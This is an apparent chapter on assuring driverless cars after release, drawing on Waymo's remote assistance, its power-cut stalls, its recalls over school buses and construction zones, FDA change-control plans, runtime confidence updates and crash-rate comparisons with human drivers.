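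An assessor should therefore ask where the car can stop at each point on its route, and which sensors and brakes it needs to get there. Driving slowly to the next lay-by may be safer than stopping at once, if the fault allows it. The assessor should also ask how a stopped car would be recovered. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. Waymo told the senator in its February 2026 letter that nobody had yet used the tool outside training.

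### Koopman's four conditions for remote assistance

Cars can also ask a person for help. Koopman thinks robotaxis currently need remote assistants to be viable for general use, except within very tight operating limits, and he names four things that have to go right.

The car must detect when it needs help from an assistant. Koopman says this problem is far from solved, because learned systems tend to be over-confident in unfamiliar situations. In the illustration above, the detector misses one hazard in ten, and the car never refers those hazards to an assistant.

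The assistant must then understand the situation. A live picture can show a person lying on the ground, but not whether the car struck them or they tripped. It also can't show a "road closed" sign that the car passed a quarter of a mile earlier.

The assistant also needs enough time and control to solve the problem. Koopman expects that understanding a complex scene can take tens of seconds or longer. Waymo says an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time to review the request. A car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres a second, so assistants can't help with sudden dangers. Waymo says its requests aren't designed for that. The Senate report raises concerns about transmission delay, which Waymo puts at a median of 150 milliseconds one way for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. For a car waiting at a junction, this delay matters much less than the time a person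 takes to answer.

Finally, assistants make mistakes that the car may be unable to catch. All seven companies in the Senate investigation said that their systems would ignore dangerous advice, but the report cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo car relied on wrong information from an assistant and passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. When a car requests help because its software can't interpret a situation with confidence, it has much less basis for rejecting the answer than for rejecting a path that leads into a cyclist it has detected.

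Outsiders can't easily check whether a company has enough assistants, because all seven companies refused to say how often their cars need help. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. It says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo (2026) described the effect on its taxis in a filing to California's utilities regulator. Its cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from an assistant that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. This caused no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above the usual number and answers took longer. Some cars stood at junctions with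 dead signals and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area at some point, and the company logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Not all the stops were related to dark signals, since the count can include cars stuck in ordinary traffic. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

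According to SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, people had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 cases, and at least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes.

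Waymo had foreseen dead traffic lights and had a rule for them. It had set up the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. The system failed because many cars needed the same people to answer these requests at once. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

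A queue can form quickly. Suppose 20 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, cars hardly wait. At 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute, and after half an hour a new request has to wait 15 minutes. The growth slows as more cars stand still and stop making new requests, but by then they are blocking the road. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so answering requests in order might not clear a jam, and staff may have to free particular cars first.

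Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about traffic lights that are out, and a way to tell its cars that an area has no power. Cars in such an area need not contact a human assistant at these lights, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). This shortens the queue of requests by removing a human check, so it is safe only if the cars handle these junctions well on their own.

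Both changes are specific to power cuts. Koopman urges companies to plan for hurricanes and earthquakes too, and to have enough assistants ready for a surge in requests. Before release, developers can simulate a surge with too few assistants and check how many cars stop, where they stop and whether an ambulance could get past.

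## Reassessing a system that changes after release

After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo removed a human check at some junctions with dead signals. Its existing safety evidence came from cars that could still request that check. Most updates weaken earlier evidence to some degree, and frequent releases leave little time to collect more.

Suppose a fleet drives 5 million miles a week and the company releases new software every six weeks. Each version then drives 30 million miles. If nobody dies, the 3/p formula supports only a claim of fewer than 10 deaths per 100 million miles, about nine times the American rate. One version would need 55 weeks to reach Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, and the company would release nine more in the meantime. The 30 million miles are more useful for assessing injuries. Human drivers would have about 23 over that distance, so a version with only five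 would clearly be doing better. A claim about deaths, however, has to draw on the record of earlier versions.

### What carries over

When a system changes, developers can keep any evidence the change could not have affected, provided they can explain why. The table shows roughly what evidence they can keep after two common changes.

| Evidence | After retraining the pedestrian detector | After moving to a new city |
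|---|---|---|
| Brake tests | Still valid if commands stay within the tested range | Still valid, except on steeper hills or new surfaces |
| List of triggering conditions | Mostly valid, but the new network may have new weaknesses | Search again for local ones, such as trams |
| Perception tests | Repeat | Repeat with local signs and road markings |
| Simulated and track drives | Repeat, because the planner gets different input | Repeat with local roads and driving habits |
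| Miles without a death | Count only as far as the versions are alike | Count only as far as the cities are alike |
| Remote assistance | Check how often the car now asks for help | Check staffing and mobile coverage |

Much of the repeated work is regression testing, which means rerunning old tests on a new version to check that what used to work still does. This takes little effort in simulation, but the new version may never reach the situation that made an old test useful, as Pretschner and colleagues' lane-change example showed.

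Retraining a neural network usually requires developers to repeat more of the safety assessment than editing hand-written code does. Engineers can trace which functions use a changed line of code and concentrate on reassessing those. They can't isolate the effects of retraining in the same way, because the same adjustable values help the network recognise pedestrians, cyclists and parked vans. If developers add 5,000 pictures of hand-held stop signs and train the network again, these shared values change, and the network may start to miss cyclists that it used to detect.

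An update can improve a network's average score while causing it to miss pedestrians it used to detect. Suppose the old network misses 200 of 10,000 test pedestrians and the new one misses 180. If the new network detects 80 of the people the old one missed, it must also miss 60 whom the old one detected. Developers should look at those 60 individually. If most are children, the update may be a bad one despite its better score.

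An update can also affect software that nobody changed. For example, engineers may have tuned the planner to a detector that finds pedestrians late but tracks them steadily. If the new detector finds them sooner but often loses them for a moment, the car may repeatedly start and stop braking.

Developers can limit how far a change spreads by keeping most of the network fixed and retraining only its last part, or by putting the new ability in a separate network. They must still test the whole car, because the planner receives different input either way.

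### Systems that adapt themselves

A maker can test an update before anyone rides in the car. When a system adapts itself during operation, the software has to do some of the checking. Most such systems use a loop of four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, demonstrate it on an unmanned underwater vehicle. The vehicle has three sensors that measure the same property of the water, such as salinity. For every 10 metres it travels, it must take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements and use no more than 120 joules on its sensors. In one test, the loop ran as follows:

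1. Monitor: the software registered that sensor 3 had slowed from four measurements a second to one.
2. Analyse: it evaluated all 147 configurations (seven combinations of sensors at 21 speeds), discarded those that broke a requirement, and chose the one with the best balance of energy and speed.
3. Plan: it put the changes in order, namely switch sensor 1 on, switch sensor 3 off, and speed up from 2.8 to 3.2 metres per second.
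4. Execute: it carried out the plan.

Without the change, the vehicle would have managed only 13 accurate measurements per 10 metres.

There are three main ways to assure a system that changes after release. Engineers can limit how the system may adapt and verify the whole permitted range before release. The system can verify each adaptation before it takes effect. Or a regulator can approve the process for making changes in advance.

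Verifying the whole range gives the firmest result when the range is small, as with an engine computer that corrects the fuel within set limits. If each of the underwater vehicle's three sensors could run at any of 50 rates, there would be 125,000 combinations, each with 147 configurations to check, or about 18 million checks in total. Calinescu and colleagues needed less than 10 milliseconds per check, so one computer could finish in about two days. With six sensors, it would need more than 6,000 years.

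### ENTRUST

Verifying during operation avoids most of this work, because the software only has to check the sensor rates that occur. ENTRUST, a method developed by Calinescu and colleagues, does part of the verification before operation and the rest during it. It also produces an assurance case, which is like a safety case but can cover other requirements.

Before release, engineers model the four steps of the loop and run a model checker, a program that examines every state the models can reach. The checker can prove that the loop never gets stuck and that a failsafe always works. The underwater vehicle's failsafe is to stop if the software finds no suitable configuration within two seconds. A thoroughly tested program then runs the verified models directly, which avoids the mistakes that translating them into code could introduce.

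The engineers also write the assurance case, but leave gaps for evidence that doesn't exist yet, such as proof that the current configuration meets the measurement and energy requirements. During operation, a second model checker produces this evidence from the latest sensor rates, and the software adds it to the case. The software stores each version of the case, so an auditor can look up why the vehicle was using a particular configuration at a particular time. Where the rules require human supervision, an operator can read the new case before approving a major change.

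The other case study was a currency-trading system with six services, such as monitoring prices and placing orders, each available from two suppliers. At least 90% of its runs had to succeed, and the services could take no more than five seconds in total. When the reliability of one price service fell from 97.6% to 90%, the software switched to a more expensive supplier. If it couldn't find a suitable combination within two seconds, it stopped placing orders.

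Calinescu and colleagues simulated failures and recoveries in both systems. They also ran 30 experiments for each number of sensors from three to six, with energy use and priorities set at random. ENTRUST chose a suitable configuration whenever one existed, and otherwise stopped the vehicle. Checking all the configurations took under 1.5 seconds for the three-sensor vehicle and under 2 seconds for the trading system.

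The time needed to check every configuration grows exponentially with the size of the system. Six sensors and 21 speeds would give 1,323 configurations. Checking them at 10 milliseconds each would take about 13 seconds, so the vehicle would have to stop and wait. Calinescu and colleagues consider this version of ENTRUST suitable for up to hundreds of configurations. In earlier work, storing recent results and checking likely configurations in advance often made the search more than ten times faster.

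Stopping for a few seconds is harmless for this vehicle, but a car at 20 metres per second travels 40 metres in two seconds and may have nowhere safe to stop. ENTRUST also assumes that the requirements are correct. If 20 measurements per 10 metres are too few to find a pollution leak, the vehicle will miss the leak even though the assurance case is complete and up to date.

### Approving the process of change

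Neither kind of verification works well for retraining, because nobody can list all the networks that might result or prove much about any of them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can approve the retraining process instead. Manufacturers normally need new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews the planned changes together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make them without applying again.

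FDA's current guidance for devices that use AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. In a hypothetical example from the 2024 edition, a manufacturer wants to retrain hospital software that sounds an alarm when a patient's condition becomes unstable, so that it gives fewer false alarms. The plan requires a significant reduction in false alarms, while the share of unstable patients detected must stay within a set margin of the original device's. If the retrained software passes, the manufacturer updates the labelling, informs users and releases it.

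Suppose the retrained software also turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer can't add this to the device's stated uses without a new application, because the plan has no method for testing predictions. The manufacturer must also follow the methods in the plan. In another example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings for patients with a particular condition. The plan allows this, but the manufacturer has to apply again because it can't use the plan's method for determining the correct answers for the test data.

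The 2024 edition recommends that a plan cover a few specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. Test data should stay separate from training data, and a change that fails its tests should not go ahead unless the cause of the failure is found to be unrelated to the plan. FDA will also consider changes that software makes automatically, including changes that differ between hospitals, and suggests setting limits on them.

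A similar plan for a driverless car could allow its maker to retrain the pedestrian detector on new images from the same cameras, with separate pass marks for children, cyclists and people at night. Expanding the ODD would need a new approval. The plan's main weakness is that its tests cover only the side effects somebody expected. Nobody would notice the 60 newly missed pedestrians if the tests compared only average scores.

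Generative AI makes such plans harder to write. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), these devices can change through a new underlying model, new prompts or new guardrails. FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring after it. Many of the devices use another company's model, and Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that this makes it hard to attribute errors to the device itself. So far these are ideas in a discussion paper, on which FDA (2026) invited comments in August.

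A driverless car could use all three approaches. Its maker could verify in advance the range of following distances the car may choose. After a sensor fault, the car could check a new configuration before using it, if the check is fast enough. Retraining would follow an approved plan.

### Keeping the argument up to date

After any of these changes, somebody has to work out which parts of the safety case still hold. Doing this by hand is laborious, and a survey by Cârlan and Gallina also found frequent errors and overestimates of how much a change affects. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) cites this survey and proposes a framework that covers design, operation and later changes.

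In the framework, engineers label each claim in the safety case with the model or proof behind it, the monitor that checks its assumptions, and the effort needed to renew its evidence. After a change, they use these labels to sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. They then seek new evidence for the invalid and uncertain claims, in an order based on effort and importance for safety. Software can rerun proofs that take little effort, and people review the difficult claims.

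The example is a robot that patrols a nuclear store and measures radiation at four points. It slows down above one radiation level, and above a higher one it stops and waits for someone to retrieve it. One model checker verifies the robot's logic, for instance that an operator cannot override it in its two hazard modes. Another calculates probabilities, such as the chance that the robot completes its patrol. When engineers save a changed list of properties for the second tool, a program reruns the checks and rewrites that part of the argument. Engineers still link the first tool's results by hand.

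Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the design phase, so there is no evidence yet that the sorting of claims works after a real change. A proof can also be sound while the requirement remains doubtful, as it is for the robot. In the verified model, the robot halts in place when the radiation is critical, but the paper's discussion calls the same mode "immediate withdrawal". Halting might leave the robot in the most radioactive part of the store, where people would have to fetch it. Rerunning the proof after every update would not settle which behaviour the operators want.

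### Updating confidence during operation

The framework would also reopen a claim when confidence in it falls below a threshold, such as 0.95. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to calculate that confidence, starting from safety performance indicators (SPIs). An SPI is a measured quantity linked to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the SPI's threshold, that counts as evidence against the claim.

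Their calculation divides an opinion about a claim into belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u), which add up to 1. With r observations for the claim and s against it,

b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2)

For example, their detector of construction cones found 2,334 cones in design-time tests and missed 106. These counts give a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of only 0.001. They then added some uncertainty, because even a large test set can be of poor quality.

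During operation, a monitor checks every camera frame and records a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. After ten frames, it computes an opinion from the number of frames with and without violations, and updates the claim in two steps. The first step combines the new evidence with the old, in effect by adding up the counts. The second moves part of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief from those ten frames. If there were no violations, the second step changes nothing. Confidence in the claim therefore rises slowly as long as there are no violations, but drops at once after a violation.

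Standard Bayesian updating has only the first step. Suppose a claim has a belief of 0.90, based on 90 observations for it and 8 against. One violation in the next ten frames leaves the belief at 0.90, because nine successes in ten is consistent with the earlier data. With the penalty, the belief falls to about 0.83 if the share of belief moved equals the new disbelief of 1/12. The car then needs nine clean groups of ten frames to return to 0.90.

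Herd and colleagues chose this departure because a violation may mean that the claim is no longer true, and a slow average would delay the response. However, the result no longer estimates how often the claim holds. The table continues the same example through ten groups of ten frames.

| Violations | Belief from counting alone | Belief with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One in the first group, then none | 0.945 | 0.90 |
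| None until one in the last group | 0.945 | 0.87 |
| One in every group | 0.90 | 0.48 |

The first two rows contain the same evidence in a different order, so counting gives the same result for both. In the third row, the detector performs just as the earlier data suggested, yet belief falls by almost half. It would keep falling towards zero, because each new group adds less to a growing total while the penalty removes the same share. The penalty also depends on group size. One violation moves 8% of the belief with groups of ten frames, but only 1% with groups of a hundred. A company could reasonably use the belief value as an alarm, but it should keep an ordinary estimate for calculating risk.

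Herd and colleagues tested the method in the simulator CARLA. In one scene, the detector missed several cones, probably because other cones hid them. Belief in the claim dropped and then slowly recovered, ending lower than at the start but with less uncertainty. In a scene without violations, belief rose. Some uncertainty remained after a short night drive because it supplied too little evidence. These runs show the rule behaves as intended, but they don't test whether a drop in confidence predicts danger.

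The simulator also supplied the true position of every cone, which a car on the road doesn't have. A real monitor would need another source, such as a second sensor or people who check recordings. The published procedure also counts a frame with no cones in range as a success. In the example, an hour on a road without cones, at ten frames a second, would raise belief from 0.90 to 0.9997. Engineers should leave such frames out.

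The method assumes that the groups of frames are independent, but one badly placed cone can spoil several groups in a row. Herd and colleagues plan to address this. They also suggest acting only when a drop in confidence persists, which prevents unstable reactions but somewhat slows the response that the penalty was meant to speed up.

### Small risks that add up

With all these methods, small risks may accumulate unnoticed if a company makes frequent updates and reassesses only what each one affects. Suppose each release's crash rate may be up to 2% higher than the last, because the tests can't reliably detect a smaller difference. With a release every six weeks, the crash rate could rise by about 20% in a year and 67% in three years, even though every release passed.

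A 2% deterioration would take a long time to detect from driving data. Feng and colleagues give a rate of 1.9 crashes per million miles for American drivers. At that rate, each version would have about 57 crashes in its 30 million miles. That number often varies by seven or eight through chance, while a 2% deterioration adds about one.

Mistakes in deciding what to retest accumulate too. If each release has a 3% chance of harming something that the engineers wrongly considered unaffected, the chance of at least one such mistake in three years is about 55%.

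As a partial remedy, FDA's 2024 edition recommends comparing each modified device with the original as well as with the last version, and assessing the combined effect of all the planned changes. If a release could be at most 5% worse than the original, the third 2% decline would exceed the limit. The tests would still have to be precise enough to detect a 5% decline, which for a car probably means using a large set of simulated scenarios that stays the same from release to release. Developers should keep part of that set hidden from the people who train the networks, who may otherwise gradually fit the car to the tests.

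Making fewer updates would also slow the accumulation, but it would leave vehicles on the road with known faults for longer. When a small update causes a problem, engineers can usually find the cause sooner than after a large one, and they can return the fleet to the previous version. A company can therefore keep releasing often if it also repeats the full assessment at fixed intervals, such as once a year, and rechecks even the claims that every earlier analysis marked as unaffected.

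## Learning from vehicles in service

A company will learn some things only from cars on the road, however carefully it reassesses an update. Waymo's driverless taxis are the best-documented case, partly because the company publishes its mileage. When Waymo decides that its cars have a safety defect, it must also file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Waymo owns the cars and usually repairs them remotely by sending new software. A recall covers every vehicle that ran the faulty software, including those that never malfunctioned.

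### Stopped school buses

An American school bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm when children get on or off. Drivers must stop and wait until the signals end.

Waymo designed its cars to do this, and also to avoid blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the problem began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted other road users' actions. After that release, when a car was waiting for a school bus, its software sometimes determined that the car was blocking the bus. The car then drove on to clear the way while the bus's signals were still active.

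Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus. In October, engineers looked into a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October an internal committee ordered an urgent fix, which reached the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. Waymo decided on 2 December to recall 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

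School districts counted more cases. The Austin district had reported 19 since the start of the school year, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in Atlanta since May. That count starts three months before the August release, so the release can't have caused any cases from those months.

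Waymo's safety chief told KSAT that the November update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. But the Austin school district counted five violations by Waymo cars in November and another on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. Some of the November violations may involve cars that were still waiting for the update, but every car had it by the time of the December violation.

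NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 that had a different cause. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up pupils on the other side of the road. The car sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them while the Waymo was waiting.

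On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether the fix was adequate. The agency noted that most of the incidents it knew of had happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

Neither statement shows whether the fix worked. The period after the fix was much longer than the one before it, the fleet was growing, and more people were watching for violations, so the later count could be higher even if each car behaved better. Waymo's reply is also weaker than it seems, because the first case in its recall report led to no citation and schools were on holiday for more than two months of the period since March.

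### Flooded roads and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. In effect, it narrowed the ODD while it worked on a permanent repair. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

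The narrower domain apparently did not keep the taxis off flooded streets. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its taxis were entering them, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

Errors in freeway construction zones have been harder to fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events. In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles.

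The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority over other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistants to help in these zones. Driverless cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, according to the filing, although Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* puts their return in July.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's next filing lists eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited two incidents, which The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* dates to 5 and 6 November. In one, three cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame.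 In the other, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic.

The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It said the new incidents followed corrective action for similar ones in May, and it will lift the ban only when Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles. Waymo had no final remedy by the end of November.

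A second recall that day concerned police officers directing traffic. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the crash behind it, on 8 May 2026. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

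### Sorting the failures by cause

A company needs to know why its requirements didn't prevent a failure, because different causes need different repairs. The requirement may be missing, or the car may fail to recognise a situation that an existing requirement covers. Two requirements may conflict, or the world may have changed since the developers wrote them. The classifications below are judgements based on the public record, and Waymo's engineers may have evidence that would change them.

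| Failure | What happened | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | The car drove on to avoid blocking the bus | Conflicting requirements |
| School bus, January 2026 | The car asked for help and got a wrong answer | Situation not recognised |
| Flooded road | The car detected the water but did not stop | Missing requirement |
| Phoenix ramp closures | The car drove past the signs | Situation not recognised |
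| Bay Area lane closures, May | The car avoided other hazards, missed the closure, or both | Conflicting requirements or situation not recognised |
| Hidden police officer | The car stopped, then moved off when it lost sight of the officer | Missing requirement |
| San Francisco power cut, 2025 | A larger fleet sent more requests than the assistants could answer | Changed world |

The school-bus rule is in the law, and Waymo had designed its cars to follow it. A longer list of traffic rules would therefore not have prevented the violations, and incomplete requirements don't explain everything that goes wrong with these cars.

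The school-bus conflict could also be described as a missing requirement, since the November fix specified that stopping for a school bus comes before keeping out of its way. Engineers could have found this omission by checking whether any two existing rules could apply at once, whereas discovering that cars need a rule about floods requires studying the conditions they drive in. With 200 rules there are 19,900 pairs, which software can list and engineers can sort through.

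Even that check might have come too early to find the conflict. Both rules were in place before August 2025, but they conflicted only when a new prediction method made the car classify itself as being in the way. As with the planner that engineers had tuned to an older detector, the update caused a problem in software that nobody had changed. Engineers therefore need to check the pairs of rules again after each major update.

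The hidden officer resembles the roadworker with the stop sign in Koopman's example because in both cases a car has to keep following an instruction after it can no longer detect the person who gave it. A requirement to stay stopped until the officer signals otherwise, even if the road looks clear, would have covered the situation that led to the crash.

The flood is harder to classify. Stopping on a fast road is dangerous, so Waymo may have weighed that danger against the danger of the water and struck the wrong balance, which would make this case a conflict. In another open case, a Waymo car struck a child near a Santa Monica elementary school in January 2026, causing minor injuries. NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough near a school at drop-off time, and how Waymo intended it to behave there. If Waymo intended only that the car obey the speed limit, a requirement for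 greater caution was missing.

### The crash record

While these failures were accumulating, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than the company's benchmark for human drivers, by Waymo's count. That is 841 fewer over more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, to the end of June 2026. The comparison counts every crash, whoever was at fault. The two figures imply about 1,026 injury crashes for human drivers over the same distance and about 185 for Waymo.

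Waymo publishes 95% confidence intervals with its crash rates. As a rough check, chance alone could move a count of 185 by about 27 in either direction, which would put the reduction between 79% and 85%. The 95% reduction in serious injuries is less certain. The difference is 55 crashes, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, which implies about 58 for human drivers and three for Waymo. With so few events, the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%. Waymo's vehicles have not yet driven far enough for the company to report deaths separately.

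The human benchmark is a larger source of doubt. Waymo builds it from police reports and mileage in the areas where it operates, then adjusts for injury crashes that people never report. Clubic gives this adjustment as 32%. Even without it, the reduction would be about three-quarters. Outsiders can check much of the calculation, because Waymo (2025) releases its miles by location and a list of crashes with their federal report numbers.

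The main independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. Companies like Waymo must report even trivial bumps, which human drivers rarely report. IIHS researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated cars for *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Their rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same places. Accounting only for chance, the reduction could be anywhere from roughly 60% to 76%.

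Both comparisons probably make the cars look somewhat safer than they are. Driverless taxis often travel empty, so fewer people can be injured in a crash (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes (Jacobs, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*). Lower speeds mean milder injuries. The human average also includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so the figures don't show how the cars compare with a careful driver.

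These objections don't explain the whole difference. Empty seats, for example, can't account for the 93% reduction in injury crashes with pedestrians, who are outside the car. On city streets, Waymo's cars have very probably injured far fewer people than human drivers would have over the same distance.

### Do good averages make complete requirements unnecessary?

Some people conclude from such figures that regulators should judge the cars by results. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of US state highway safety offices, told Smart Cities Dive that consistent data over millions of miles should count for more than a viral video or an isolated incident. Nobody has a complete list of requirements for human drivers either. Crash counts also include crashes caused by dangers that no analyst thought of.

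Restricting vehicles can also lead to injuries. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles in the spring of 2026. By the company's figures, human drivers would have had about 155 more injury crashes over that distance. A regulator who took the whole fleet off the road because of the school-bus violations could easily have caused more injuries than it prevented.

An average crash rate can hide a failure that the cars repeat. Waymo's 12 citations for passing school buses came within about seven weeks, when its fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week. That is about one citation per 1.2 million miles. Its cars have an injury crash about once every 1.5 million miles, so the two are about equally common. None of the violations ended in a collision, so they do not appear in the crash statistics.

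If one such violation in 1,000 injured a child, an injury would happen once in 1.2 billion miles at the rate the cars were cited. That is more than four times the distance in Waymo's report, and the statistics would still look excellent when it happened. The risk per violation may well be lower, since Waymo says the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing the buses, but the crash record can't show whether that ability is enough to prevent injuries.

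Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake, whereas human drivers' mistakes vary. For example, seven cars drove into construction lanes in the Bay Area on a single day. The repetition is dangerous, but finding the fault is worthwhile because one repair can remove it from thousands of cars.

Averages also apply only to the conditions in which the data were collected. Waymo uses a benchmark for surface streets, and the IIHS study covers a period before the company's driverless cars used freeways. Neither could have been used to predict the 13 construction-zone events in spring or the 11 closed-lane incidents in autumn. Crash rates can differ between cities too. In Austin, where Waymo was still testing and had driven few miles, the IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers.

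The reply to Adkins is therefore right that the averages have limits, but the averages are still true. They are the best available evidence on overall harm, though engineers can't work out from them what to change. To find out, a company has to investigate individual incidents, including those that hurt nobody.

### What to record

Waymo first noticed the school-bus problem in an event with no crash and no citation. Other companies can follow this example by keeping a record whenever:

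- the car breaks a traffic rule or enters an area that is closed to it
- another road user has to brake hard or swerve because of the car
- the car changes its mind about an object at close range, as Uber's did in Tempe
- a remote assistant's answer contradicts what the sensors recorded
- police, schools, emergency services or passengers complain.

Records from outside the vehicle are essential, because a car can't report a situation it failed to recognise. In Austin, cameras on the school buses filmed vehicles passing the stop arms, so the district had a record that didn't depend on Waymo's perception software.

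Crash reports leave out other important events. Early in March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and The Verge Today notes that such delays rarely appear in the data companies must send to the federal government. Passengers can also notice problems. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* quotes a man whose taxi sped up among construction signs in May while police chased it.

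The company also has to count the encounters that went well, because ten violations in 1,000 encounters with stopped buses is a rate 100 times as high as ten in 100,000. The IIHS researchers warned that reading crash descriptions by hand will become unsustainable as fleets grow, and near misses are far more numerous than crashes. Software therefore has to do most of the sorting, with people checking a random sample.

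### From one incident to a class of scenarios

If engineers correct the system's behavior only for the exact situation in an incident, the same fault will probably return in a slightly different form. The school-bus case can show how to widen the search to similar situations.

1. Reconstruct what the car detected, predicted and decided, and find where it first went wrong. Here the car saw the bus and stopped, then wrongly judged that it was in the way.
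2. Describe the fault without the details of the day: the car gave up a duty to stay stopped because it believed it was blocking a priority vehicle.
3. Vary the details that could matter, such as the number of lanes, the side from which the car approaches, a half-hidden stop arm, and other drivers who pass the bus.
4. Look for the same fault elsewhere. A car that leaves its place to let a bus through might also cross a red light to make way for an ambulance.
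5. Search old recordings for cases that nobody noticed at the time.

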